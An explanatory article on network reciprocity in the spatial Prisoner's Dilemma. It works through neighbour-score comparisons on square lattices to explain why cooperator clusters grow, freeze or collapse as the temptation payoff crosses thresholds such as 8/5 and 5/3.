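# Network reciprocity on lattices and its breakdown when the benefit of defecting is high

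## The game, the lattice and the two meanings of benefit

Network reciprocity, sometimes called spatial reciprocity, is the survival of cooperation in a population whose members interact with, and imitate, only a fixed set of neighbours. Cooperators can then form clusters, where they mostly meet other cooperators. The idea is part of evolutionary game theory, which studies how the frequencies of competing behaviours change when the more successful ones spread. The standard model of network reciprocity dates from 1992, when Martin Nowak and Robert May placed cooperators and defectors on a square grid and found that the two could coexist indefinitely, although cooperators would die out in a population without structure. But when the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is high enough, most clusters fail and defectors take over nearly all of the grid.

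### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the game behind the model, two players each cooperate (C) or defect (D). Nowak and Sigmund (1999), in *Games on Grids*, interpret cooperation as helping in a common enterprise and defection as withholding help. Two cooperators each earn the reward R, and two defectors each earn the punishment P. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S.

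| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | R | S |
| A defector earns | T | P |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Nowak and Sigmund give the example T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0. Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the better choice whatever the other player does. Yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each.

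In the evolutionary version, each player carries a strategy instead of working out the best choice, and payoffs determine which strategies become more common. Hauert (2002) interprets this process in two ways in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*. In the biological interpretation, payoff is reproductive success. In the cultural one, an individual compares itself with a randomly chosen member of the population and, if that member earned more, copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. In continuous time, both interpretations lead to the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average.

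### Why defection wins when everyone meets everyone

A population is well mixed when every member is equally likely to meet every other. Let ρ be the share of cooperators, and let each player play z games against random opponents. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, write the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors as

U_C = z[Rρ + S(1 − ρ)]

U_D = z[Tρ + P(1 − ρ)]

Subtracting the first from the second gives the defectors' lead:

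U_D − U_C = z[(T − R)ρ + (P − S)(1 − ρ)]

Both T − R and P − S are positive in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so defectors earn more than cooperators at every value of ρ. The right-hand side of the replicator equation, dρ/dt = ρ(1 − ρ)(U_C − U_D), is therefore negative whenever both strategies are present, and ρ falls towards zero.

With the example payoffs and z = 4, cooperators earn 10.8 on average and defectors earn 14.8 when 90% of the population cooperates. When only 10% cooperates, they earn 1.2 and 5.2. Defectors lead by 4 in any mix, but the population's average payoff falls as cooperation declines, from 12 when all cooperate to 4 when all defect.

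Having few partners does not help cooperators by itself, because the number of partners z only multiplies defectors' lead. Szabó and Fáth point out that the well-mixed result holds in a large population both when every player is a partner of every other and when each player has only z partners, drawn afresh at random every round. Even if z is four, cooperation disappears in the second case, because the chance that a partner cooperates is ρ for cooperators and defectors alike. To survive, cooperators need to meet each other more often than that.

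Hauert sorts the known ways to sustain cooperation into repeated encounters between the same individuals, reputation, and spatial structure. Unlike spatial structure, repetition and reputation require players to remember or recognise others, so that they can direct their help at those who help. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had already put the game on a grid in his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*. His players copied their most successful neighbour, but they also met their neighbours repeatedly and could retaliate. His main strategy was Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. Nowak and May used a grid on which players could not retaliate.

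### The Nowak–May model

In their model each cell of a square grid holds one player, who is either an unconditional cooperator or an unconditional defector. A round has the following steps:

1. Every player plays the game once with each neighbour and adds up the payoffs.
2. Every player compares its own total with its neighbours' totals and picks the strategy of whoever scored highest. This is the imitate-the-best rule.
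3. All players adopt the strategies they have picked at the same moment. This is synchronous updating.

A biologist can read the second step as colonisation, in which the offspring of the most successful occupant take over the cell. The steps involve no chance, so the starting pattern and the payoffs determine everything that follows. This makes the model a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by a fixed local rule.

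Two definitions of "neighbour" are common. The von Neumann neighbourhood consists of the four cells that share a side with a given cell, and the Moore neighbourhood consists of all eight cells around it. A player's next strategy depends on its neighbours' scores, which depend in turn on the neighbours' own neighbours. The area of influence is therefore larger than the neighbourhood, with 13 cells for von Neumann and 25 for Moore.

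Implementations differ slightly in how they treat the grid's edges and tied scores. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, joins the opposite edges of a 100 × 100 grid so that every cell has eight neighbours, whereas the textbook chapter *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a grid with borders, where a player on a side has five neighbours and one in a corner has three. In some versions a player keeps its strategy when scores tie, while in the textbook version it picks at random among the top scorers. A cooperator and a defector tie for the top score only at isolated values of T, so this choice rarely affects the outcome.

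#### One parameter

If every player has the same number of neighbours, the four payoffs can be reduced to two free parameters, T and S. Adding a constant to all four payoffs raises every player's total equally, and multiplying all four by a positive number preserves the ranking of totals. Since players respond only to this ranking, one can always shift and rescale the payoffs so that R = 1 and P = 0.

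Nowak and May also set S = 0, which leaves T as the only parameter. This restricts the game, because S now equals P and the strict ranking P > S no longer holds. A player facing a defector earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects. Szabó and Fáth note that some authors call this a "weak" Prisoner's Dilemma, and that Nowak and May found the same qualitative behaviour on the grid when S was slightly below zero. The simplification is therefore fairly safe near S = 0, but it may not be safe for games in which cooperators lose a lot to defectors.

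With these payoffs, a player with n cooperating neighbours scores n if it cooperates and nT if it defects. At T = 1.5, for example, a cooperator with six cooperating neighbours scores 6 and a defector with three scores 4.5, so a player who sees both, and nobody with a higher score, copies the cooperator. Scores can take only a few values, and the outcome of a comparison changes only when T crosses a ratio of two neighbour counts, so raising T changes the grid's behaviour in steps.

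In a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, cooperators earn zρ and defectors earn Tzρ, so any T above 1 eliminates cooperation. Any cooperation that survives on a lattice at T > 1 is therefore due to the fixed neighbourhood.

#### Playing against oneself

Nowak and May often had each player also play one game against itself, a convention known as self-interaction. Nowak and Sigmund relate it to Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which each strategy also played a copy of itself. Self-interaction adds R = 1 to each cooperator's score and P = 0 to each defector's.

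A threshold for T is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model includes self-interaction. Self-interaction gives a cooperator one extra point, which is a lot when its score would otherwise be at most 8. According to Szabó and Fáth, the range of T in which both strategies keep invading each other on the Moore lattice runs from 8/5 to 5/3 without self-interaction and from 9/5 to 2 with it. The textbook chapter reproduces a well-known run of the original model at T = 1.85, with self-interaction, in which clusters grow, collide and break up while about 32% of players cooperate. Without self-interaction, T = 1.85 is beyond the range in which clusters can grow.

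### What network reciprocity consists of

Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, summarises network reciprocity as the idea that who interacts with whom matters. The effect arises when cooperators meet more cooperators than defectors do. Suppose 30% of a population cooperates and each player has eight partners. In a well-mixed population, everyone meets 2.4 cooperators on average. On a lattice, the same 30% can form clusters, so that a cooperator inside a cluster meets eight cooperators while a defector far from any cluster meets none.

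According to EvoLudo, Christoph Hauert's site of interactive tutorials, cooperators lose to defectors along the boundary of a cluster but make up for it through interactions with each other inside. Imitation also has to be local. A defector at the boundary compares its score with those of its neighbours, some of which are cooperators with many cooperating neighbours of their own. If one of these cooperators has the highest score in the neighbourhood, the defector switches to cooperation and the cluster grows by one cell.

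The term "network reciprocity" is a little misleading, because players in the model don't return favours or punish defection. Cooperators help every neighbour, and they benefit from cooperation only because imitation tends to put copies of a strategy next to each other.

### Two quantities called b

Nowak and May wrote b for the payoff a defector gets against a cooperator. Nowak's 2006 account also uses b and describes it as the "advantage for defectors". This b is the temptation T, and a larger value is worse for cooperators.

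A second literature uses b for something else. In the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, presents the Prisoner's Dilemma in this form, with b > c > 0. Two cooperators each receive b and pay c. The four payoffs are

R = b − c, S = −c, T = b, P = 0

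The confusion is understandable, because a defector's payoff against a cooperator in this game is also b. But b is part of R, the payoff each cooperator gets when two cooperators meet, so raising the benefit raises both payoffs by the same amount.

To compare the game with the Nowak–May model, divide all four payoffs by b − c so that mutual cooperation pays 1. With r = c/(b − c), the result is

R = 1, S = −r, T = 1 + r, P = 0

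The quantity r is the cost of cooperating divided by the net gain from mutual cooperation, so it falls as b/c rises. With c = 1 and b = 3, the raw payoffs are R = 2, S = −1 and T = 3, and dividing by R gives S = −0.5 and T = 1.5. With b = 10, the raw payoffs are R = 9, S = −1 and T = 10, and dividing by R gives S ≈ −0.11 and T ≈ 1.11. Raising b from 3 to 10 more than triples the defector's raw payoff but cuts the defector's advantage over a player in mutual cooperation from 50% to 11%.

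| Benefit-to-cost ratio b/c | r | T when R = 1 | S when R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.11 | −0.11 |

A high benefit-to-cost ratio thus corresponds to a low T and a milder dilemma, so raising b has opposite effects in the two models. In the rule that b/c must exceed the number of neighbours, b is the benefit a donor provides, and a larger b helps cooperators. Clusters of cooperators break down at a high b in the Nowak–May model because b there is the defector's payoff.

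The two games also differ in S, so converting T is not enough to compare them. Aydogmus (2026), in *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities*, separates the effects of T and S by treating T − R as the temptation to defect and S − P as the risk of cooperation. Nowak and May vary the temptation and hold the risk term at zero, which puts their game on the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game. In the Snowdrift game, S is greater than P, so cooperating against a defector is better than defecting. In the donation game, the temptation is r and the risk term is −r, so a cooperator's loss to a defector grows by the same amount as the defector's gain.

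The difference can change which of two neighbours on the lattice scores higher. For example, a cooperator with five cooperating and three defecting neighbours may be next to a defector with three cooperating neighbours. In the Nowak–May game at T = 1.5, the cooperator scores 5 and the defector 4.5. In the donation game with b/c = 3, where T is also 1.5, the cooperator loses 0.5 to each of its three defecting neighbours and scores only 3.5, while the defector still scores 4.5. At b/c = 10, the cooperator again scores higher, with about 4.67 to the defector's 3.33. A threshold for T in the Nowak–May game therefore does not translate directly into a threshold for b/c.

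The effect has the same direction in both games. EvoLudo reports that cooperators in the spatial donation game can thrive when r is small but go extinct at larger r, because the benefit from clustering becomes too small. Larger r means higher T and lower b/c.

In a well-mixed population, cooperation fails as soon as T exceeds 1. On a lattice, clusters of cooperators can survive at higher values of T, but in Segovia-Martin's simulations on a Moore lattice without self-interaction, cooperation drops abruptly near T = 5/3.

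## How a block of cooperators survives and grows

The value 5/3 comes from counting neighbours at the edge of a block of cooperators. On a Moore lattice without self-interaction, a cooperator scores 1 for each cooperating neighbour and a defector scores T for each. Whether a block grows, stays the same or disappears depends on how its best scores compare with those of the defectors around it. The simplest case is a single block on a grid where everyone else defects.

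### The smallest blocks

A lone cooperator has eight defecting neighbours and scores 0. Each of those defectors has one cooperating neighbour and scores T, so the cooperator switches to defection in the first round.

In a 2×2 block, each cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3. A defector next to one of the block's sides touches two cooperators and scores 2T, and a defector diagonally outside a corner touches one and scores T. If T is below 3/2, the cooperators outscore all twelve surrounding defectors, so each of those defectors copies a cooperator. According to Nowak, the block grows from 4 cooperators to 16 and then 36. If T is above 3/2, every cooperator has a defecting neighbour that scores more than 3, so all four switch to defecting after one round.

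A 2×3 block of cooperators grows as long as T is below 5/3, because the two cooperators in the middle score 5, while the best-placed defectors outside touch three cooperators and score 3T. When T is between 3/2 and 5/3, the block adds a row along each long side and becomes a 3×4 block, which keeps growing. Nowak also describes a "walker", a group of ten cooperators that moves across a grid of defectors when T is in the same range. A single walker changes little, but two that collide can start a cluster that spreads over the grid.

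### The 3×3 block

The 3×3 block is the smallest square with a cooperator who has no defecting neighbours. These are the scores in and around it, with cooperators in bold:

| | | | | |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| T | 2T | 3T | 2T | T |
| 2T | **3** | **5** | **3** | 2T |
| 3T | **5** | **8** | **5** | 3T |
| 2T | **3** | **5** | **3** | 2T |
| T | 2T | 3T | 2T | T |

Three comparisons determine what happens next.

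- **3 against 2T.** The defector diagonally outside a corner touches only one cooperator, who scores 3. The best defectors near it score 2T. It switches to cooperation if T is below 3/2.
- **5 against 3T.** The three defectors along each side all touch a side cooperator, who scores 5. The best defector near them scores 3T. They switch if T is below 5/3.
- **8 against 3T.** The side and corner cooperators all touch the centre, who scores 8, and a defector who scores 3T. They stay cooperators if T is below 8/3.

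Below 3/2, the block therefore grows in every direction into a 5×5 square. Between 3/2 and 5/3, it grows along its sides but not at its corners, forming a 5×5 square without the four corner cells, with 21 cooperators in all. In the next round it fills in those corners and adds three cells along each side, for a total of 37. Between 5/3 and 8/3, the block does not change. Above 8/3, the eight outer cooperators all defect at once, and the lone cooperator left in the centre defects one round later.

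| T | 2T | 3T | Number of cooperators, starting from 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 25, then 49 |
| 1.55 | 3.1 | 4.65 | 21, then 37 |
| 1.7 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 9, then 9 |
| 2.7 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 1, then 0 |

#### What protects a frozen block

The block stays frozen at T = 1.7 even though its side cooperators score 5 and the defectors next to them score 5.1. Under the imitate-the-best rule, each player copies the highest scorer in its whole neighbourhood. All eight outer cooperators touch the centre, which scores 8, so they keep cooperating. A side cooperator would switch if it compared itself only with the defector next to it.

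The centre's high score keeps the cooperators around it cooperating, but the defectors outside the block are one cell too far away to copy the centre. The best cooperator any of them can copy scores 5, less than the top defector score of 5.1, so they keep defecting and the block doesn't grow.

The same protection works for larger blocks. Szabó and Fáth note that any rectangle of cooperators with both sides at least three cells long can survive up to T = 8/3. A strip two cells wide has no fully surrounded cooperator, however long it is. Its best cooperators score 5, so the strip disappears once 3T exceeds 5.

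Simulations closely match this count. In *Global Patterns from Local Interactions*, Wiederien and Udwadia ran the game without self-interaction on a 20 × 20 grid with opposite edges joined. At T = 1.7, in runs that began with a few scattered defectors, the surviving cooperators formed rectangles such as 3×3, 3×5 and 6×7. When T was above 8/3, no cooperators remained at the end of runs that began with one to three defectors. Segovia-Martin sorted surviving clusters by shape over 1,000 runs at each value of T. Above T = 5/3, they were all complete rectangles with sides of three or more.

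Other shapes fail because of their notches. In an L-shaped cluster, the defector in the inner corner touches five cooperators and scores 5T. At T = 1.7 this is 8.5, more than any cooperator can score, so the cooperators next to it defect. A missing outer corner does less harm. In the 21-cell shape at T = 1.7, each corner defector scores 5.1 and touches a cooperator who scores 7, so it switches to cooperating. The cluster becomes a 5×5 square and then stops changing.

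### Straight edges and other payoffs

The comparison of 5 with 3T is not special to the 3×3 block. Along any straight edge, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, while the defector opposite has three cooperating neighbours and five defecting ones. Nowak and Sigmund use this to state the condition for all four payoffs. The cooperators' edge moves forward by one cell per round if

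5R + 3S > 3T + 5P

With R = 1 and P = 0, this becomes T < S + 5/3, the form Hauert gives. A negative S lowers the limit on T, because each cooperator on the side of the block loses |S| to each of its three defecting neighbors.

In the donation game, a cooperator on the side of the block receives b from each of five neighbours and pays c to help each of its eight neighbours, while the defector facing it receives b from each of three. The edge advances if 5b − 8c > 3b, or b/c > 4. The block is frozen when b/c is between 1.6 and 4, since the cooperator at the centre earns 8(b − c), which exceeds 3b when b/c > 1.6. These limits hold only for the imitate-the-best rule.

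The common example payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 do not meet the condition, because a side cooperator earns 15 and the defector opposite earns 17. Hauert concludes that a spatial population with these payoffs ends up defecting everywhere. That conclusion is too strong for the strict imitate-the-best rule. Under that rule, an isolated 3×3 block of cooperators would survive because its centre earns 24, although it would not grow.

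Self-interaction raises all the limits, because the corners of a 3×3 block then score 4, the sides 6 and the centre 9. The conditions 4 > 2T and 6 > 3T both give T < 2, so there is no longer a range of T in which the block grows only along its sides. It grows in all directions when T is below 2, and neither grows nor shrinks when T is between 2 and 3.

### Hauert's fundamental clusters

*Fundamental Clusters in Spatial 2×2 Games* (Christoph Hauert, 2001) describes a fundamental cluster as the smallest cluster whose growth determines what happens to the whole population. This is a 3×3 block on the Moore lattice and a 2×2 block with the von Neumann neighbourhood. In the 2×2 block, each cooperator has two cooperating and two defecting neighbours and scores 2 + 2S, while each defector next to the block touches one cooperator and scores T. The block grows if T < 2 + 2S, or T < 2 when S = 0.

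Larger rectangles of cooperators plausibly behave like the 3×3 block, because the block already has the scores that occur along a long straight edge, where cooperators score 8 inside and 5 at the edge, and defectors just outside score 3T. A larger rectangle has more players with each score but adds no new comparisons between neighbours' scores.

Hauert tested the rule in 2002 on 51 × 51 grids, varying S and T between −5 and 5. When 20% of players cooperated at the start and everyone imitated the best, the level of cooperation changed sharply along the line T = S + 5/3, as the rule predicts. When 80% cooperated at the start, the line was mostly hidden, because frozen blocks formed in the first few rounds and kept cooperation going even at values of T where the rule predicts that no block can grow.

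Hauert's results support the rule as a rough boundary, but they can't show that cooperation collapses at exactly T = 5/3. He changed S and T in steps of 0.2, so with S = 0 the values of T nearest 5/3 were 1.6 and 1.8. He also let each run settle for only 24 rounds before measuring, and warned that populations near an abrupt change can take extremely long to settle.

### Blocks with neighbours

The rule's larger weakness is that it treats the block as isolated. On a real grid, other cooperators are often nearby and raise the scores of the defectors between them and the block.

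Suppose a stray cooperator stands two cells out from the middle of one side of a 3×3 block, with one defector in between. The defector touches four cooperators and scores 4T, which is more than the side cooperator's 5 whenever T is above 5/4. At T = 1.55 the defector scores 6.2, so the block doesn't grow on that side in this round. Without the stray, it would have grown there. The delay is short if the stray is alone, because it scores 0 and becomes a defector in the same round.

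Two stray cooperators can destroy the 3×3 block. At T = 1.7, if both are next to the defector opposite the middle of one side, that defector has five cooperating neighbours and scores 8.5, more than the centre cooperator's 8. The three cooperators along that side then defect, leaving a 2×3 block. A block of that size cannot survive when T is above 5/3, and it disappears one round later. Above T = 2, even one stray in the right place can destroy the 3×3 block, because a defector with four cooperating neighbours scores 4T, which is then more than 8.

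*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a simulation study of cooperation among organisations, describes a rectangle of at least 3×3 cooperators as stable if its edges are clear enough, with no "satellite" cooperators close by, and there are no defectors inside. A defector inside is worse than a satellite nearby, because at the centre of a 3×3 block it would score 8T and all eight cooperators around it would copy it at once.

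Szabó and Fáth note that cooperators also stop advancing where the fronts of two growing blocks close in on a line of defectors. If the line is one cell wide, each defector touches six cooperators and scores 6T, which is 8.4 at T = 1.4. The defectors therefore take over the edge rows of both blocks, although either block alone would have grown in every direction. The line is now three cells wide, and its outer defectors score only 4.2, while the cooperators facing them score 5. The outer defectors switch back to cooperating, and the cycle repeats.

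Nearby cooperators can also help a small cluster grow, or at least make it hard to tell which cluster is growing. Wiederien and Udwadia report a run at T = 1.55 in which a 2×2 cluster began to expand after 98% of players had defected. An isolated 2×2 block cannot expand at this value of T, because its cooperators score 3 and the defectors next to it score 3.1. But the remaining 2% of a 20 × 20 grid is eight cooperators, and a 2×2 block contains only four. The cluster was probably larger than described or had other cooperators beside it. A 2×4 block, for instance, would have grown.

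In Segovia-Martin's simulations, only about 21% of players cooperated after 100 rounds at T = 1.65, down from 43% at T = 1.60, even though an isolated 3×3 block can still grow at T = 1.65. He attributes the fall to clusters of other shapes, which supplied most of the growth at lower T but stop expanding or break up from about T = 1.60. This fits the scores at notches, because irregular clusters have many notches, and from T = 8/5 a defector in a notch scores more than any cooperator.

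Under the imitate-the-best rule, the straight edges of an isolated block advance one cell per round whenever 5 exceeds 3T. Segovia-Martin also treats 5 − 3T as the speed of the edge, so that growth slows as T approaches 5/3, but this is misleading for an isolated block. The difference is better read as a margin of safety, which near 5/3 is so small that one extra cooperating neighbour gives a defector the higher score.

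The rule of thumb also depends on players always copying the best scorer. Hauert found that frozen blocks survive whether players update together or one at a time, but not when a player may copy any better-scoring neighbour with a probability that depends on the difference in scores. A side cooperator with 5 points then sometimes copies the defector with 5.1 instead of the centre with 8. In the online tutorial *2×2 games*, Hauert (2003) gives T < S + 5/3 as a rough limit for deterministic imitation and adds that noise tends to shrink the range in which clusters survive.

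## How defectors advance as the temptation rises

Clusters of cooperators stop growing at T = 5/3, but they can still survive, so this limit alone doesn't explain why defectors end up with nearly the whole grid. The rest of the explanation is how defectors spread among cooperators. The simplest case is a single defector on a grid of cooperators, with the Moore neighbourhood, no self-interaction, the imitate-the-best rule and synchronous updating.

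### One defector among cooperators

The defector has eight cooperating neighbours and scores 8T. Each of those neighbours scores 7, because one of its neighbours defects, and every other cooperator scores 8. If T is above 1, the defector has the highest score on the grid, so all eight neighbours copy it, which produces a 3×3 square of defectors.

Nowak shows in chapter 9 of *Evolutionary Dynamics* (2006) that what happens next depends on T. Defectors earn nothing from each other, so their scores fall sharply once they have defecting neighbours. These are the scores in and around the square, with defectors in bold. Every cooperator farther out scores 8.

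| | | | | |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | **5T** | **3T** | **5T** | 6 |
| 5 | **3T** | **0** | **3T** | 5 |
| 6 | **5T** | **3T** | **5T** | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The corner defectors score 5T, and every other player in the table touches at least one of them. The outcome depends on how 5T compares with 6, 7 and 8.

- **T below 6/5.** All eight outer defectors touch a cooperator who scores more than 5T, so they switch back. The centre touches only defectors and stays as it is. The lone defector then spreads again, and the pattern alternates between one defector and nine.
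- **T between 6/5 and 7/5.** The corner defectors each touch a cooperator with 7 and switch back. The side defectors touch no cooperator with more than 6, so they keep defecting. This leaves a cross of five defectors. Each arm of the cross scores 5T and touches a cooperator with 7, so the arms switch back one round later. The number of defectors runs 1, 9, 5 and then 1 again.
- **T between 7/5 and 8/5.** No defector touches a cooperator who scores more than 5T, and every cooperator around the square touches one who scores 8. Nobody switches, and the square stands still.
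- **T above 8/5.** The corner defectors now outscore every cooperator on the grid. All sixteen cooperators around the square copy them, and it becomes a 5×5 square.

A lone defector spreads whenever the temptation T is above 1, but the expansion lasts only when T is above 8/5. Below 8/5, the defector's first eight copies reduce its payoff so much that the expansion stops or reverses.

The same count works for other shapes. A cooperator at the edge of a large cluster usually touches another cooperator that scores 8. A defector with n cooperating neighbours can therefore convert the edge cooperator only if T > 8/n.

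| Position of the defector | Cooperating neighbours | Converts cooperators when T exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 1 |
| End of a line one cell wide | 7 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 |
| Middle of a line one cell wide | 6 | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 |
| Corner of a square | 5 | 8/5 = 1.6 |
| Straight edge of a large block | 3 | 8/3 ≈ 2.67 |

These values account for much of what Nowak saw on a 100 × 100 grid. At T = 1.10, lines of defectors did not change, because the defector at the end of a line scores only 7.7. At 1.15 it scores 8.05, and the ends of the lines began to oscillate. At 1.35, defectors in the middle of a line score 8.1, and whole lines pulsed between one and three cells wide. At 1.55, the defectors formed an irregular, static network. Cooperators remained the majority in all of these runs. When T is below 8/5, thin lines of defectors can widen, but widening lowers the defectors' scores and stops their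 advance.

### Corners and straight borders

Two comparisons decide the contest between large areas of cooperators and defectors.

At a corner of their territory, defectors have five cooperating neighbours and score 5T. They advance if this exceeds the 8 points of a cooperator with only cooperating neighbours:

5T > 8, or T > 8/5

Along a straight border, cooperators advance under the same condition as at the sides of a block:

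5 > 3T, or T < 5/3

Nowak calls this pair the corner-and-line condition. Between 8/5 and 5/3 both inequalities hold, so defectors advance at corners while cooperators advance along straight lines. EvoLudo's *Evolutionary kaleidoscopes* likewise notes that clusters of cooperators can expand along straight boundaries but are vulnerable at corners and along rugged boundaries.

Defectors can break through a straight border without a full corner if one cooperator in the front row switches to defection. The lecture notes *Spatial evolutionary games with imitation* include this case as an exercise. Like a defector in a notch, the new defector has five cooperating neighbours. At T = 1.7 it scores 8.5, and all five copy it. The six defectors form a bump three cells wide and two deep, whose two corners also score 8.5. After another round, the bump has grown to fifteen defectors.

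The opposite flaw has no such effect. If one defector in the front row switches to cooperation, it has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3. The defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbours each and score 6.8, while the best cooperator it touches scores 6, so the new cooperator goes back to defecting in the next round. Irregularities in the border therefore favour defectors, whether they start on the defectors' side or the cooperators' side.

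### Between 8/5 and 5/3

Both conditions apply in a 5×5 square of defectors at T = 1.65. Each corner defector scores 8.25 and converts the five cooperators it touches. The defector in the middle of each side touches no corner. The highest-scoring defector near it scores 4.95, but the cooperators facing it score 5, so it switches to cooperation. The defectors gain twenty cells and lose four, which leaves 41 in a shape with a dent in every side.

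The dents create new corners and edges, and the pattern soon becomes very complicated. Nowak followed it for 128 rounds on a grid large enough that the pattern never reached the edge. The defectors' territory kept growing, and inside it clusters of cooperators moved, expanded, collided and broke apart. The territory's outline was square whenever the number of rounds was a power of two, and similar structures recurred as it grew. In *The spatial dilemmas of evolution* (1993), Nowak and May called such patterns "dynamical fractals".

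On a small grid with joined edges, the growing pattern runs into itself. The rules are the same in every direction, so a pattern that begins with one defector stays symmetrical however complicated it becomes. Nowak and May named these sequences "evolutionary kaleidoscopes". Because a finite grid has a finite number of arrangements and the rules involve no chance, an arrangement must eventually recur, and the sequence repeats from then on. Nowak notes that this can take an extremely long time.

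Inside the growing fractal, the share of cooperators settles near 30%. Nowak found the same share in runs that began with cooperators and defectors placed at random. The positions keep changing while the share hardly moves, which he calls a "dynamic equilibrium". A 3×3 block of cooperators on a grid of defectors also grows in a similar fractal-like way at these values of T.

Segovia-Martin's average of 21% cooperators at T = 1.65 is lower than Nowak's figure but does not necessarily contradict it. Segovia-Martin stopped each run after 100 rounds, and any grid on which cooperators had died out, or had not yet recovered from early losses, would lower the average. His cluster count is consistent with constant change. From about T = 1.60 to 1.66, a typical grid held 60 to 65 clusters that had changed since the previous round and almost no unchanged ones.

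### The takeover above 5/3

At T = 1.7 the 5×5 square of defectors again gains five cells at each corner, but it no longer loses the middle cell of each side, because the defectors there now have a neighbour who scores 5.1, while the cooperators facing them still score 5. The number of defectors grows from 25 to 45 instead of 41.

Defectors are hardly stronger at T = 1.7 than at 1.65, but the small difference matters a great deal because it recurs all over the grid. Their corners beat the surrounding cooperators at both values. Below T = 5/3, cooperators lose cells where the border is irregular but win others back by pushing straight borders forward. Above 5/3, they can no longer push straight borders forward, so most of these gains stop while the losses continue.

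The border with a single flaw shows the same pattern. At T = 1.65, the flaw grows into a bump of defectors while cooperators advance along the rest of the border. At T = 1.7, the bump still grows, but the rest of the border does not move.

Cooperators can still fill in a missing corner cell if T is below 7/3 and no other cooperators nearby raise the defectors' scores, but a cluster can't grow beyond its straight sides this way.

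Defectors therefore erode any cluster of cooperators whose outline gives a defector five or more cooperating neighbours. A cluster with a dent in its side loses the cells around it, which usually opens new dents. The erosion stops only when a cluster has no dents and no other cluster close by, so the frozen 3×3 blocks and larger rectangles are all that remain.

Nowak divides the range into three parts. Below 8/5 only clusters of cooperators can keep growing, above 5/3 only clusters of defectors can, and in between both can. On his grid at T = 1.70, the pattern was static again, as at low T, but now consisted mostly of defectors with a few clusters of cooperators.

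Few such clusters survived in Segovia-Martin's runs, which started from a random mix of equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. At T ≈ 1.67, the share of cooperators was about 0.0002, or an average of two on a grid of 10,000 players. The smallest surviving block contains nine, so at least three quarters of his runs must have ended with no stable block. The conditions at corners and borders explain why the drop happens around this value of T, but they don't predict how many rectangles will form in the first few rounds.

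Defectors take over almost completely in practice at T = 5/3, but this is not a strict extinction threshold, because isolated rectangles of cooperators can survive up to T = 8/3.

### The original window, from 9/5 to 2

Nowak and May's best-known results come from the version with self-interaction, which adds one point to every cooperator's score. The two conditions become

5T > 9, or T > 9/5

6 > 3T, or T < 2

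The contested range moves from 1.6–1.67 to 1.8–2 and becomes three times as wide. The thresholds for a lone defector also shift, and it now stays alone up to T = 9/8, because its payoff of 8T must exceed 9 before any neighbor copies it. From 9/8 to 7/5, the pattern alternates between one and nine defectors. From 7/5 to 8/5, the alternation includes a cross, and from 8/5 to 9/5 the defectors form a static 3×3 square.

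Nowak and May gave the average share of cooperators in the pattern that grows from a single defector in this range as 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 0.318. *On the geometric structures in evolutionary games on square and triangular lattices* (Burovski, Malyutin and Shchur, 2018) traces this figure to the 1993 paper.

The figure of 0.318 also holds for random starts, where there is no symmetrical pattern. Kolotev, Malyutin and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games*, simulated grids of up to 100 × 100 players with 25 random starts for each value of T. As T passed 9/5, the average share of cooperators fell from between 0.7 and 0.9 to about 0.3. Individual measurements varied much more above 9/5 than below it, though the variation was smaller on larger grids.

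Kolotev and colleagues also measured the clusters of defectors. At T = 1.79 most were small, most commonly around ten cells. In the middle of the size range, the frequency fell by a factor of about 2.7 for every 8 extra cells. At T = 1.81 the distribution had a long tail, in which the same fall took about 56 extra cells. Raising T by 0.02 had this effect because it took 5T from just under 9 to just over 9.

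The kaleidoscope pattern starts from one defector among cooperators. They mistakenly describe it as starting from one cooperator among defectors, but a lone cooperator disappears after one round.

Burovski and colleagues followed 900 players for 10,000 rounds. Between T = 9/5 and 2, unlike in the other windows, every player kept changing strategy, on average about every four rounds. Just below T = 9/5, only 13 players changed strategy at all, and they did so nearly every round.

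A passage in *Evolutionary Dynamics* gives the correct range for the game without self-interaction, 8/5 < T < 5/3, but uses thresholds from the game with self-interaction, stating that 5T is larger than 9 and 3T smaller than 6. In this range, 5T should be compared with 8 and 3T with 5. At T = 1.65, for example, 5T is 8.25, so with a threshold of 9 the defectors' corners would not advance.

### Four neighbours

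With the von Neumann neighbourhood, a cooperator can score at most 4. A defector at the tip of a protrusion has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3T, so defectors advance from such tips when 3T > 4, or T > 4/3. A defector at the corner of a square block has two cooperating neighbours and scores 2T, while the cooperators facing it score 3, so cooperators retake corners when 3 > 2T, or T < 3/2. Nowak reports shifting patterns and kaleidoscopes when T is between 4/3 and 3/2.

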